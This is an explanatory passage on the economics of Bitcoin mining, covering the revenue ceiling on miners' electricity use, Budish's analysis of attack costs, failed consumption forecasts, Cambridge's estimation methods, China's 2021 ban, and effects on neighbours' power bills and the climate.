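
### From dollars to terawatt-hours

The ceiling on spending also limits how much electricity miners can use. Gonzalez-Barahona (2021), in *Factors determining maximum energy consumption of Bitcoin miners*, divides miners' revenue by the price of power to find the most they could use without a loss. At 450 new coins a day and an illustrative price of $65,000 a coin, miners receive about $10.7 billion a year, excluding transaction fees. That buys about 213 TWh at 5 cents per kWh, the average that Cambridge's electricity index assumed for miners, or about 152 TWh at 7 cents.

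Miners also have to pay for hardware, which lowers the maximum. If *p* is the price of a kilowatt-hour and *h* is the cost of the hardware for each kilowatt-hour it uses during its life, Gonzalez-Barahona's formula becomes

$$\text{maximum energy} = \frac{\text{revenue}}{p + h}.$$

Hardware cost per kWh varies widely between machines. At June 2021 prices and assuming a two-year machine life, Gonzalez-Barahona put it at 13 euro cents for a new Antminer S19j Pro and 4 euro cents for the less efficient S9 SE. With power at 5 euro cents per kWh, hardware would make up almost three-quarters of the total cost for the S19j Pro and a little over two-fifths for the S9 SE. The middle row of this table uses Budish's assumption of a 40% hardware share for the industry, and the last row doubles the coin's price.

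| Coin price | Share of revenue spent on hardware | Maximum at 5 cents per kWh | Maximum at 7 cents per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| $65,000 | None | 213 TWh | 152 TWh |
| $65,000 | 40% | 128 TWh | 92 TWh |
| $130,000 | 40% | 256 TWh | 183 TWh |

The first row still matters in the short run. An owner who has already paid for a machine will keep it running as long as the coins it earns are worth more than the electricity it uses. So after the coin's price falls, miners can for a while spend nearly all their revenue on electricity and recover little or nothing of what they paid for their machines.

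Doubling the coin's price doubles the maximum electricity use miners can afford, because revenue doubles while electricity and hardware prices stay the same. In a boom, though, manufacturers may raise hardware prices, which would leave less money for electricity. Miners can reach the new maximum only once they have had time to buy more machines, and actual use can stay well below it, as forecasters found between 2017 and 2020.

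In Gonzalez-Barahona's most extreme scenario, a coin is worth €100,000, the reward is 6.25 coins plus high fees, power costs 1 euro cent per kWh and hardware is free. Miners would then use at most 4,380 TWh a year, about 17% of the world's electricity use on Cambridge's figures. They couldn't buy that much at 1 cent, because the supply at that price would run out long before. The market reply depends on miners' own demand driving up the price of power enough to stop them. The zero-profit formula can't show whether that would happen, because it takes the price as given.

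### Why better chips don't save energy

The formula doesn't include the machines' efficiency. Suppose every miner switched to machines that used half the electricity per guess, and nobody tried to make more guesses than before. Their power bills would halve and their rewards would stay the same, so mining would become very profitable, and newcomers would enter until the profit was gone. The earlier example of ten miners upgrading one after another depended on each trying to get ahead of the others, but with free entry, the ten couldn't keep total electricity use down even if they all agreed to save energy.

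In the middle row of the table, at 5 cents, the network uses 128 TWh a year, a steady load of 14.6 GW. With machines that need 20 J/TH, that power supports a hash rate of about 731 EH/s. If 10 J/TH machines replace them at the same cost per kilowatt of power draw, the hash rate settles at 1,462 EH/s and the network still uses 128 TWh a year. Budish quotes an earlier statement of this conclusion from the Bitcoin Wiki: "More efficient mining gear does not reduce energy use of the bitcoin network."

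More efficient machines can still reduce electricity use, because they often cost more. If the new machines cost twice as much per kilowatt, miners spend a larger share of their revenue on hardware, and electricity use falls to about 92 TWh. This saving comes from the price of the machines, so equally expensive machines with no gain in efficiency would save just as much electricity, and efficient machines that cost no more than the old ones would save none.

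Semret (2022), in *Dynamics of Bitcoin mining*, calls individual miners "efficiency-seeking" and their collective behaviour "efficiency-neutral". Semret adds that if the price of electricity doubled, the network would spend the same amount and use half as much. The effect is smaller when hardware costs are included. In Semret's example, doubling the price from 5 to 10 cents cuts use from 128 to 80 TWh, a fall of 37.5%. More expensive electricity still reduces the network's consumption in the long run, while using electricity more efficiently does not.

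Semret argues that none of the energy is wasted, because the spending itself protects the ledger. This is a fair reply to the claim that miners do a fixed job inefficiently, but it doesn't show that users need as much protection as the reward happens to buy.

### How much spending security requires

Budish's second condition concerns that protection. Someone with more computing power than all the honest miners together can take back a payment. For example, an attacker can sell coins to an exchange while secretly building an alternative series of blocks that omits the payment. Once the exchange has handed over the dollars, the attacker publishes the secret blocks. If they contain more work than the honest ones, everyone's software accepts them, and the attacker has both the dollars and the coins.

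If an attacker uses *A* times the honest miners' computing power for the time of *t* blocks, the cost is *A* × *t* × *Nc*. Free entry makes *Nc* equal to *P*, so an attack that would bring in *V* is unprofitable only if

$$P > \frac{V}{A \times t}.$$

In Budish's main case, the attacker makes payments for an hour and the recipients wait another hour before handing anything over. The cheapest attack uses 1.43 times the honest computing power for about 14 blocks, which costs as much as 20 block rewards. To be safe, the network must pay miners at least 5% of the amount at risk for every block, or every ten minutes. Protecting against a $1 billion theft would cost $2.6 trillion a year, and protecting against a $40 billion theft would cost as much as the world produced in 2023. At $65,000 a coin, the actual reward of about $203,000 per block would deter thefts only up to about $4 million.

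The network may be even less secure than these figures suggest. The attacker also collects the rewards for the secret blocks, and Budish proves that these would pay for the whole attack under ideal conditions, in which the attacker is as efficient as the honest miners and neither the difficulty nor the coin's price reacts. Longer waits reduce the cost of protection. If the payments and the wait together take a week, protection against a $1 billion theft costs about $48 billion a year.

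The required payment grows in proportion to the amount at risk, so securing a thousand times as much money costs a thousand times as much. In the version published in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Budish (2025) contrasts this with law enforcement, where society pays a fixed cost for courts and police and can then protect a very large number of transactions cheaply. A bank doesn't need enough guards to defeat every possible gang, because robbers also fear the police and prison.

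Bitcoin has carried far more than $4 million without losing it this way, so the simple version must be wrong or incomplete. Budish attributes the difference to specialised hardware. An outside attacker would have to buy about as many mining chips as the honest miners own. If the attack destroyed confidence in Bitcoin, the chips would become worthless, and the attacker would lose their full price rather than just the cost of running them for a few hours. Assuming that hardware makes up 40% of mining costs and that the annual discount rate is 50%, Budish calculates that this makes a given level of security about 2,500 times cheaper. At $65,000 a coin, the network could then deter thefts of up to roughly $10 billion.

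Digitopoly's *A limit to Bitcoin scale?*, a plain-language account of the argument, notes the irony that Nakamoto wanted anyone with an ordinary computer to be able to mine, but Bitcoin may be safe only because specialised chips ended mining on ordinary computers.

Budish doubts that this protection is reliable, because it works only if an attack would ruin Bitcoin. Someone who wanted to ruin it, or who had bet on a fall in its price, would not be deterred in the same way. In April 2024 the outstanding Bitcoin futures contracts at the main cryptocurrency exchanges were worth about $24 billion, more than the machines would cost. The protection also weakens if many old machines are idle because they are too inefficient for normal mining, but are still good enough for a short attack. An attacker could buy them cheaply and pay for little else besides electricity. A fall in Bitcoin's price could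 leave many machines idle in this way.

Courts could punish an attacker, and users could agree to ignore the attacker's blocks. Budish accepts that either response might work but points out that the network would then rely on the kind of trust it was meant to replace.

There is some evidence that the danger is real. In May 2018, weeks after Budish first circulated the paper, attackers used this method to steal about $18 million from users of Bitcoin Gold, a smaller relative of Bitcoin. Bitcoin's own record has so far supported the more favourable version of the argument.

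The security condition gives people who keep large sums in Bitcoin a reason to want miners to spend more, and so use more energy. But it doesn't increase what miners are paid. The software issues the same number of coins whether the ledger protects a thousand dollars or a trillion, so miners receive more only if the coin's price or the fees rise.

### What determines the size of the prize

In July 2010 miners received 7,200 coins a day, worth 8 cents each, or $576 in total. In the example above they receive 450 coins a day, worth about $29 million in total. The ceiling on spending has risen about 50,000-fold, even though miners receive 94% fewer coins. Nearly all of the increase came from people's willingness to pay more for a coin, which the models of mining take as given.

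Halvings lower the ceiling, and if the coin's price never changed, miners' spending would eventually depend on fees. A price that doubles every four years is enough to offset the halvings. Semret calculates that in early 2022 miners' annual income was 1.8% of the value of all existing coins. After the 2024 halving, with about 20 million coins in existence, the figure is around 0.8%.

Semret uses this relation to dismiss the fear that a successful Bitcoin could consume a huge part of the world's energy, arguing that Bitcoin's value relative to electricity is what matters. The relation is correct, but it doesn't support this reassurance, because the zero-profit condition can also hold when consumption is very high. Budish mentions the investor Peter Thiel's prediction that all bitcoins together will be worth more than $100 trillion. If miners received 0.8% of $100 trillion a year, or about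 $800 billion, and spent 60% of it on power at 5 cents per kWh, they would use about 9,600 TWh a year, nearly two-fifths of the world's present electricity consumption. Power would become much more expensive before they reached that level, and later halvings would cut the total.

The closest thing to a limit on the prize in this literature is Budish's argument that Bitcoin would attract an attack if it became valuable enough. That limit would come from theft, and neither scarce electricity nor competition among miners plays any part in it. Competition keeps miners from spending more than the prize is worth for long, and also pushes them to spend most of it. A buyer who pays more for a coin raises the amount they can spend, and no miner has to decide that the industry should grow. (The ceiling also depends on the number of coins being fixed, and a contest whose prize grew with the contestants'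 spending might have no ceiling at all.)

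## 2017 to 2020: forecasts of unlimited growth and why they failed

By 2018 economists had shown that miners' income limits their spending. The two most widely reported forecasts of the period did not account for that income. Newsweek reported that mining was on course to use all of the world's energy, and a paper in *Nature Climate Change* projected that Bitcoin alone could push global warming past 2°C. By 2020 both forecasts were too high by a factor of hundreds. But they failed largely because Bitcoin's price stopped rising for a while, so their failure is weaker evidence of a limit on electricity use than it appears.

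### All of the world's energy by 2020

Newsweek's *Bitcoin Mining on Track to Consume All of the World's Energy by 2020* (2017) appeared on 11 December, when one bitcoin was worth about $16,500, twenty times its price at the start of the year. Its figures came from the *Bitcoin Energy Consumption Index* on Digiconomist, a website run by the researcher Alex de Vries. The index estimated that mining used 33 TWh a year, about as much as Denmark, and that this had risen 25% in the past month. If that growth continued, mining would use as much energy as the United States by 2019 and as much as the whole world by the end of 2020.

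Growth of 25% a month multiplies consumption by about 15 in a year, 212 in two years and 3,080 in three. At that rate, mining's consumption would have grown from 33 TWh to 480 TWh in December 2018, 7,000 TWh in December 2019 and 102,000 TWh in December 2020, over four times the world's electricity use.

The article itself called this "purely hypothetical" and mentioned the investor Marc Bevand's view that the index was 1.5 to 3.6 times too high. Jezard (2017), in *In 2020 Bitcoin will consume more power than the world does today*, an article for the World Economic Forum, stated the hypothetical as fact. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, in *Talking Sense About Bitcoin Electricity Use*, called Newsweek's headline an invalid extrapolation and added that miners use electricity, not energy in general. Forecasters had made the same mistake in 1999, when Forbes predicted that the internet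 economy would use half of the grid's electricity within a decade.

Under the zero-profit condition, the forecast of electricity use implied a forecast of the coin's price. After the halving of May 2020, miners would receive only 900 new coins a day. To buy 102,000 TWh a year at 5 cents per kWh, they would have needed about $5.1 trillion a year, so each coin would have had to sell for more than $15 million.

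Some further growth was reasonable to expect, though, because consumption could have risen several times over without a further rise in the coin's price. At $16,500 a coin and 1,800 new coins a day, miners were earning $10.8 billion a year in December 2017. That would have bought 217 TWh of electricity if they had spent nothing on hardware, and they were using at most 33 TWh.

### Past 2°C on Bitcoin alone

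In *Bitcoin emissions alone could push global warming above 2°C*, Mora, Rollins and colleagues (2018) asked what would happen if people adopted Bitcoin as quickly as they had adopted other popular technologies.

They first estimated emissions for 2017. For each block, they picked a machine at random from a list of mining hardware and multiplied its energy per guess by the expected number of guesses. Then they looked up which company had claimed the block, which country it operated in and how that country generated its electricity. The total was 69 million tonnes of greenhouse gases.

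To project growth, they recorded what share of Americans used each of 40 technologies, including dishwashers, credit cards, flush toilets and e-book readers, in every year after its introduction. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the average and applied it to the roughly 314 billion cashless payments made worldwide each year. Bitcoin handled 0.033% of these in 2017. In the projection, every later transaction causes the same emissions as one in 2017, which works out at 665 kg.

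Mora and colleagues estimated that Bitcoin's cumulative emissions would be enough to push warming past 2°C within 16 years on the median adoption curve, 11 on the fastest and 22 on the slowest. The University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa announced in *Bitcoin can push global warming above 2°C in a couple decades* (2018) that this could happen as soon as 2033. The researchers wrote that they couldn't predict Bitcoin's fate, and their claim depended on wide adoption. Critics disputed both whether adoption could be that fast and whether the emissions would follow from it.

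### What the replies attacked

*Nature Climate Change* published three replies in 2019, and Mora and colleagues answered them in the same journal.

Dittmar and Praktiknjo (2019), in *Could Bitcoin emissions push global warming above 2 °C?*, objected that the original forecast tied energy use to the number of transactions. A miner makes the same guesses whether a block holds one payment or thousands, and in principle a block could be any size. Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2019), in *Implausible projections overestimate near-term Bitcoin CO2 emissions*, also made this their main objection. They added that the forecast was inconsistent because it calculated emissions from difficulty for 2017 but from transactions for every later year.

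Bitcoin's energy use doesn't depend directly on the number of transactions, but the two are indirectly linked. If Bitcoin handled most of the world's payments, people would probably pay far more for a coin, and miners could then afford far more electricity. Mora and colleagues were therefore wrong to multiply by the number of transactions, but a very successful Bitcoin could still use a lot of power.

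Houy (2019), in *Rational mining limits Bitcoin emissions*, objected that miners who want a profit won't keep running machines that lose money, so the value of the rewards limits emissions. In the 2017 estimate, each transaction used about 1,100 kWh, which costs $55 at 5 cents per kWh. At full adoption, mining would use 345,000 TWh a year and cost $17 trillion in electricity alone. Unless the coin's price rose enough to cover that, users would have to pay around $55 in fees per transaction, even for small purchases.

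Masanet and colleagues rebuilt the whole calculation and found further errors. The most serious one for the 2017 figure was choosing machines at random from a list that included many old models that were no longer profitable. If a list contains one machine that needs 100 J/TH and another that needs 1,000, random choice gives an average of 550, even if nobody can afford to run the worse machine. Removing the unprofitable models cut the estimate of electricity use in 2017 from 114 TWh to 28 TWh. With more recent data on power generation as well, the emissions estimate fell from 69 million tonnes to 15.7 million.

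The adoption curves also started too steeply. For many technologies, Mora and colleagues had treated the first year with data as the first year of use. Edison began selling electric power in Manhattan in 1882, but their data for it start in 1908, when 10% of American households already had it. In the fastest scenario, Bitcoin's transactions grew 750-fold in two years, from 104 million in 2017 to 78 billion in 2019, although they had been growing by a factor of 1.3 to 2.3 a year.

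One less convincing objection from Masanet and colleagues is that the projection held the efficiency of mining machines constant for 100 years. That assumption is unrealistic, but adding efficiency gains would have lowered the forecast even though, under free entry, such gains don't lower actual consumption. Masanet and colleagues also wrote that difficulty drives energy use, when difficulty only follows from the machines that miners add. Houy's objection about rewards therefore gets closest to the cause.

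### What happened instead

Bitcoin's price fell by 80% in the year after its peak of about $20,000 in December 2017. At $4,000 a coin, miners' income would have bought at most 53 TWh of electricity a year at 5 cents per kWh, and the hash rate dropped in late 2018. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in *Bitcoin energy use* that mining used around 45 TWh in 2018 and 29 TWh in the first half of 2019. The Daily Hodl (2020), a cryptocurrency news site, reported that the Cambridge index stood at 59 TWh a year in July 2020, or 0.27% of the world's electricity.

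The table compares these estimates with growth of 25% a month from December 2017. The November 2018 figure is a peer-reviewed estimate that the IEA quotes, and the 2019 figure is double the IEA's half-year figure.

| Date | Annual use at 25% monthly growth | Estimated annual use |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | 384 TWh | 46 TWh |
| First half of 2019 | 940 TWh | 58 TWh |
| July 2020 | 33,300 TWh | 59 TWh |

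The projected date for passing 2°C, 2033, is still seven years away, but Bitcoin diverged from the projection almost immediately. The median scenario had 11 billion transactions in 2020, which would have caused about 7.3 billion tonnes of emissions. The IEA estimated actual emissions in 2019 at 10 to 20 million tonnes a year. Even at Cambridge's estimate of 39.8 million tonnes for 2024, mining would take about 21,000 years to emit the amount Mora and colleagues used as the threshold for 2°C.

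Exaggerated claims continued anyway. In June 2020 the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung reported that Bitcoin used about as much electricity as Germany. Sedlmeir, Buhl and colleagues persuaded the newspaper to change the article. In *Recent Developments in Blockchain Technology and their Impact on Energy Consumption* (2021), they calculated that Bitcoin could have used at most a fifth as much.

Consumption kept growing, however. If Bevand was right about the index, mining used between 9 and 22 TWh in December 2017, so it grew roughly three- to sixfold by July 2020, although the coin's price had fallen. Miners were still expanding toward the amount of power they could afford. Nothing in these years suggests that they stopped expanding because their own demand had made power too expensive.

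### How to estimate what nobody can meter

All of these estimates depend on assumptions about miners' behaviour. Digiconomist used the simplest method, assuming that miners spend 60% of their revenue on electricity and pay 5 cents per kWh. If they receive $10 million a day, they spend $6 million on power and buy 120 million kWh, or about 44 TWh a year.

Because this method calculates energy consumption from miners' revenue, the 25% monthly growth that Newsweek extrapolated was mostly growth in miners' income during a price bubble. The method also can't show whether miners spend more than they earn, because it assumes what share of their revenue they spend.

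The Cambridge index, which the university's Centre for Alternative Finance launched in July 2019, uses more information. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, it starts from the hash rate and a list of over 100 mining machines. Each day it works out which machines would earn at least the cost of their electricity. If *R* is miners' daily revenue, *H* the hash rate in terahashes per second and *P* the price of electricity per joule, the least efficient machine worth running uses

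$$\theta = \frac{R}{86{,}400 \times H \times P}$$

joules per terahash, where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. With revenue of $10 million a day, a hash rate of 120 EH/s and power at 5 cents per kWh, the threshold is 69 J/TH. The model assumes that miners switch off anything worse. It smooths the threshold over 14 days, because people don't react to every movement in the price.

Cambridge then publishes three figures. For the lower one, it assumes that every miner uses the most efficient machine on the market. For the upper one, it assumes that they all use the least efficient machine that still earns enough to cover its electricity costs. The best guess uses a mix of the profitable machines. Cambridge adds 1% to the lower figure, 10% to the best guess and 20% to the upper figure for cooling and other overheads.

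The upper figure is equivalent to the spending ceiling. If every machine is exactly at the threshold, total power is *H* times *θ*, which equals revenue divided by the price of electricity because the hash rate cancels out. In the example, that is 73 TWh a year, or 88 TWh with overheads. The index's method always puts the best guess below this figure, except when no machine on the list is profitable. A chart of the index that shows miners staying within their income is therefore not evidence that they do.

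The lower figure is more useful as a test because it depends only on the hash rate and the specifications of the most efficient machine. If it exceeded the amount of electricity miners could afford, either the ceiling or the assumed electricity price would be wrong. Sedlmeir and colleagues calculated both figures for early 2020, before the halving. The minimum was about 60 TWh a year, and the maximum miners could afford at 5 cents per kWh was about 120 TWh. The minimum was therefore below the ceiling, but not by a huge margin, since the two would have been equal at 10 cents per kWh.

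The hash rate also gives some evidence of how miners behave, since it doesn't depend on anyone's view of what is profitable. Bitcoin's price fell in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and the hash rate fell by less. When the price recovered, so did the hash rate. The hash rate dropped again after the halving in May while the price stayed roughly constant, as one would expect if miners with old machines or expensive power were switching off. But it rose significantly a week later without a matching rise in price, which Sedlmeir and colleagues attribute partly to higher transaction fees.

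Other assumptions also affect the estimates. The IEA added 42% for cooling and other overheads, based on data from Chinese facilities, while the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance adds 10%, based on conversations with miners. That difference alone changes the total by more than a quarter.

### The 2023 revision

In August 2023 Cambridge reduced its estimates of Bitcoin's electricity use from 104.0 to 89.0 TWh for 2021 and from 105.3 to 95.5 TWh for 2022. Neumueller (2023), in *Bitcoin electricity consumption*, explains that the old model gave every profitable machine less than five years old an equal share of the hash rate. In a boom, old machines became profitable in theory, so the model counted large numbers of them as back in use. In its results for December 2017, most of the network's devices came from two Bitmain series released in 2013 and 2014.

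The same thing happened in 2021, when mining was extremely profitable. But after China banned mining that year, miners had so little space that even new machines sat in warehouses, so they would not have used that space for old ones. The revised model gives newer machines more weight and assumes that a machine starts running two months after its release.

Unusually, Cambridge could check this against data that don't depend on the profit assumption. US import records list the weight of mining equipment that arrived between March 2022 and March 2023. Neumueller used the computing power per kilogram of typical new machines to estimate that these imports could add about 56 EH/s, or 147 EH/s worldwide if other countries bought in proportion. The actual hash rate rose by 131 EH/s, from 201 to 332. This is close to the estimate, although some of the last deliveries were probably not yet running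 and some old machines must have left the network.

Sales by Canaan, one of the three main manufacturers, also suggest that the old Cambridge model underestimated the share of new machines. Canaan's newest machine model accounted for 45% of the computing power it sold from 2017 to 2021. The revised Cambridge model attributes 21% of the network's hash rate to machines less than a year old, up from 12% in the old one. Cambridge didn't raise its estimate to 45% because Canaan has less than a fifth of the market and a sale doesn't prove that a machine is running.

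Both checks look at which machines people used, not at how much electricity they consumed. Still, they support the conclusion that miners in 2021 were further below their ceiling than the index had shown, because they lacked places to plug machines in. The later Cambridge survey, in which firms reported their own hardware, is better evidence of the same kind, but it covers only about half of the network.

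The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance had already reversed one change to its index. Its *Change Log* records that in July 2021 the Centre added an outside estimate of how many older Bitmain machines were running, and in May 2022 removed it for all past years because the estimate had probably overstated their number. Differences of 10 or 15 TWh between two years are therefore hard to interpret.

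### Models that let miners leave

In April 2020, a month before the halving, Lasi and Saul used their model of the hash rate to ask whether the network had reached "peak hash". In the model, miners add machines when mining is profitable and remove them when the day's revenue doesn't cover the electricity bill. Lasi and Saul assumed that bitcoin's price would stay at around $7,300 and that machines would get no more efficient. Under these assumptions, the modelled hash rate drifts down from 110 EH/s towards 60 EH/s after the halving.

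Bitcoin's hashrate was 201 EH/s by March 2022. The projected decline depended on a condition that didn't hold, because bitcoin's price had risen several times over. Lasi and Saul had warned that a higher price or better hardware could prevent the decline. Their model describes how miners behave much better than Newsweek's extrapolation does, but it couldn't predict how much electricity miners would use because it needs the price as an input.

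Dai, Kou and colleagues (2021), in *Bitcoin mining and electricity consumption*, asked directly whether electricity use would grow indefinitely. They extended Prat and Walter's model, in which nobody ever switches off a machine. In the new version, a miner buys a machine when its expected revenue covers both its price and its running costs, and retires it for good when expected revenue no longer covers the running costs. Between those two points, miners do nothing. The result is that the total cost of electricity, *k*, stays within a fixed range relative to revenue, *R*:

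$$A \le \frac{k_t}{R_t} \le B.$$

From September 2018 to May 2020, miners spent between 33% and 83% of their revenue on electricity. At those shares, miners who earn $10 billion a year and pay 5 cents per kWh use between 66 and 166 TWh a year. In Prat and Walter's model, the share could rise without limit after a fall in revenue, because the machines would keep running however little they earned.

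Dai and colleagues conclude that electricity use "cannot grow indefinitely" because miners' revenue bounds it. But their model puts no bound on revenue, which follows a random path with an upward trend. Because *A* is greater than zero, electricity use must grow without limit if revenue does. The theorem rules out electricity use outgrowing revenue indefinitely, but leaves open the possibility that worried the public, which was that both would keep growing together.

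The model predicted hash rates fairly well. Dai and colleagues fitted it to 20 months of data, predicted the next three months, and repeated this five times. It beat Prat and Walter's version every time, though only barely in the summer of 2021, when China's ban removed nearly half of the network, a drop neither model could have predicted. To get this accuracy, they had to add "impetuous" miners, who join regardless of the market, at a rate of 54% to 87% of the hash rate per year. These miners partly correct for the model's simplifying assumption that new and old machines retire in equal proportion. Still, the fit is weaker support for a theory of rational entry than it appears, because it depends on so many miners ignoring profits.

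They checked their electricity figures against the Cambridge index, which also assumes that miners run only profitable machines. The two were therefore almost certain to agree, and their agreement is little evidence that the model is right. They also used the old version of the index, so the 2021 figure that the model matched was too high.

### Bitcoin as a paperclip maximizer

As mining's power use attracted attention, some people interested in AI risk began comparing Bitcoin to Bostrom's paperclip maximizer. In one informal online exchange, a participant described a kind of AI that is "pretty dumb" at its core but pays outsiders for whatever intelligence it needs. Another thought Bitcoin already looked like this. It has no engineers, but its rewards led companies to design better and better chips, and its electricity use kept growing. The same person imagined miners buying weapons to defend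 the network and eventually filling the universe with mining machines.

One objection was that the number of bitcoins is finite, so miners will eventually receive only what users are willing to pay in fees. Someone replied that this is probably true of Bitcoin, but that other cryptocurrencies need not have the same limit, since anyone can copy the software and remove the cap on the number of coins. By the respondent's account, these other cryptocurrencies used around half of all mining electricity.

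The comparison is right that a system can draw in resources and expertise without a plan of its own, but the argument about the cap overlooks that miners are limited by how much buyers spend on coins. Miners' income rose about 50,000-fold despite a fixed supply of coins, because people paid more for each one. Removing the cap from a copy wouldn't make its miners rich, since printing twice as many coins doesn't make buyers spend twice as much on them. Sedlmeir and colleagues found that the electricity use of proof-of-work currencies closely tracks their market value. On that basis, they estimated that all of them together used about 1.5 times as much electricity as Bitcoin alone, and at most not much more than twice as much. A copy of Bitcoin with unlimited coins adds to electricity use only to the extent that people want to buy its coins.

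## 2021 to 2024: bans, unpaid costs and a change of protocol

Until 2021, changes in miners' income explained most of the changes in mining's electricity use. That year China, which had more than half of the world's Bitcoin mining, banned it. In September 2022 Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, stopped using proof of work. Electricity use recovered after China's ban, which shut down miners but could not remove the reward they had been competing for. It has not recovered after Ethereum's switch, which abolished the reward. In the same years, economists began to measure the costs of mining to people who had no part in it.

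### China's ban

Nearly 90% of Chinese mining took place in four provinces with plenty of cheap power: Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia, Sichuan and Yunnan. On 21 May 2021 a committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, promised a crackdown on Bitcoin mining and trading. *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026) describes how three of these provinces followed within a month. Inner Mongolia published its measures on 25 May, Xinjiang ordered miners at industrial plants to shut down on 9 June, and Sichuan told electricity companies to stop supplying miners on 18 June. The stated aims were to cut carbon emissions and free up electricity.

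Cambridge estimates miners' locations from the internet addresses they use to connect to several large mining pools, whose members combine their guesses and share the rewards. Its data show no mining in China in July and August. On 3 July the Bitcoin software cut the difficulty by 28%, its largest cut ever, because the previous 2,016 blocks had taken more than 19 days instead of the intended 14.

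Bitcoin's mining difficulty had passed its old peak by January 2022, 253 days after reaching it, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026). The same recovery took 364 days after the price crash of 2011. The difficulty was still below its October 2025 peak 374 days later, mainly because the coin's price had fallen. A ban on about half of the network therefore held the difficulty down for less time than a loss of income did. The miners were also lucky in 2021, since the coin's price more than doubled between July and November.

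### Why the difficulty rule rewarded replacements

In 2021 miners received 900 new coins a day, so a miner in Texas with 1% of the hash rate could expect 9 of them. If half of the network shut down, this miner would have 2% of what remained, but blocks would come half as often, so it would still get 9 coins a day (2% of 450). It would get 18 coins a day only after the software halved the difficulty, and its electricity bill would be the same as before.

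Because of the reset, China's ban benefited miners elsewhere. The July cut alone gave every machine still running about 39% more coins a day, so anyone with a spare machine and somewhere to plug it in had a good reason to do so until the hash rate recovered. Without the reset, the ban would only have slowed the output of coins.

Rivals also expand when a government closes factories that make an ordinary product, because the shortage raises the price. But the higher price makes customers buy less, so rivals replace only part of the lost output. Bitcoin's output is fixed, so if the coin's price doesn't fall and electricity costs the same elsewhere, other miners eventually replace all of the lost computing power.

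### Where the machines went

Customs records show part of the move. George and colleagues compared trade in mining machines with trade in similar electronics, such as scanners and keyboards. After the ban, Chinese exports of mining equipment to countries with large mining industries rose by 30% relative to the other products, mostly because of sales to the United States. American imports of mining machines rose by 58% by the same measure. This increase included imports from countries other than China, so American miners were expanding and not just taking in second-hand Chinese machines.

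By December 2021 the United States had 38% of Bitcoin mining, China 21% and Kazakhstan 13%, according to Cambridge figures quoted by the Congressional Research Service. China's share had recovered from zero within a few months because some miners kept mining illegally or had only hidden their location. Electricity use in Sichuan never fell measurably. George and colleagues suggest this may be because miners there could connect directly to small dams, out of regulators' sight.

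The miners who left often moved to dirtier grids. Fortune (2022) reported estimates that hydropower's share of Bitcoin's electricity fell from 33% to 17% between 2020 and the summer of 2021, while natural gas rose from 16% to about a third. Renewables' total share fell from 42% to 25%.

George and colleagues estimated how much electricity the ban saved by comparing the four mining provinces with the rest of China before and after May 2021, allowing for weather and season. The four provinces together used 4,679 gigawatt-hours (GWh) less per month, or about 56 TWh a year. By the same method, five American mining states used about 25 TWh a year more. Much of this came from coal plants over 18 years old, which ran for an extra 1.8 hours a day in those states while similar plants elsewhere were winding down. In a combined estimate for both countries, the US increase offset 31% of the electricity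 the ban saved and 37% of the reduction in fossil-fuel generation.

The real share was probably higher. The combined estimate of China's reduction, about 81 TWh a year, seems too high because it is close to the 89 TWh that Cambridge estimates the entire Bitcoin network used in 2021. If the reduction was the more plausible 56 TWh, the American increase alone offset about 45% of it. The calculation also leaves out Kazakhstan and Russia, although a cruder comparison of national totals found no clear increase there.

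According to Cambridge's revised figures, the whole network used more energy in 2022 than in 2021. The ban may still have reduced consumption, because mining might have grown faster without it. The shortage of places to plug in machines was a physical limit, but only until new sites were built.

### What miners' neighbours paid

In New York, as in many wholesale electricity markets, the most expensive power plant needed at a given moment sets the price for everyone in the area. Suppose a town uses 100 MWh an hour, all from a dam at $20 per MWh. A miner arrives and uses another 20 MWh an hour, which has to come from a gas plant at $30 per MWh. Everyone now pays $30. The miner pays $600 an hour for its own electricity, but none of the extra $1,000 an hour that the town now pays for the same amount of electricity as before.

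Benetton, Compiani and Morse (2023), in *When cryptomining comes to town*, estimated the size of this effect in upstate New York, where they found mines in 15 communities. Because electricity prices and electricity use affect each other, they used movements in Bitcoin's price, which change how much power miners want but should affect households' demand only through the price of electricity. From these they estimated how far miners pushed up that price and how other customers responded.

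The average household paid an extra $88 a year and the average small business an extra $168. In total, households paid $204 million more and small businesses $92 million more. Towns with mines collected almost $40 million in additional taxes, about 14% of what customers lost. Electricity producers gained at least $62 million, so some of that loss went to others in the economy.

These amounts may be too high, although the finding that miners raised their neighbours' bills is more certain than the size of the increase. An extra $88 a year is about $7 a month for every household in the region, most of them far from any mine. By comparison, in Plattsburgh, a small city with two mining companies, mining contributed to an increase of nearly $10 in the average household's bill for January 2018, an unusually cold month just after Bitcoin's price peaked. Benetton and colleagues adjust for temperature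 in several ways and get similar results, but a few months like that one could still have a large influence on their estimates.

In line with the market reply, miners' demand drove up the price of electricity in New York, but it did so for everybody. Households were much less able than miners to respond. When the price rose 10%, households used only 0.7% less electricity, and small businesses used 1.7% less. The higher price that is supposed to restrain miners therefore also harms other customers, who keep paying it for as long as mining remains profitable.

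Plattsburgh, New York, stopped approving new mines for a year from March 2018, and the state regulator let municipal utilities charge miners a higher rate. In 2022 the state suspended permits for new mines for two years.

In China, provinces set electricity prices and rarely changed them, so miners' demand could cause shortages instead of higher bills. Benetton and colleagues compared inland Chinese cities with and without mines. After miners arrived, investment in buildings and equipment fell by 19% a year and wages fell by 10%. These effects are very large for one industry, and the cities that attracted miners may already have been heading into economic decline for reasons the comparison doesn't account for.

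### Climate damage per dollar of coin

In *Economic estimation of Bitcoin mining's climate damages* (2022), Jones, Goodkind and Berrens compared the harm from mining's emissions with the value of the coins. They multiplied the estimated electricity used per coin by the average emissions rate of the grids that miners used, and valued the harm at $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

From 2016 to 2021, mining a dollar's worth of Bitcoin caused 35 cents of climate damage on average, compared with 4 cents for gold. Bitcoin's figure falls between those for beef and gasoline. The damage reached $1.56 per dollar of Bitcoin in May 2020. It fell to 25 cents in 2021, but only because Bitcoin's price had risen faster than its emissions. Climate damage from mining totaled $3.7 billion that year, out of $12 billion for all six years.

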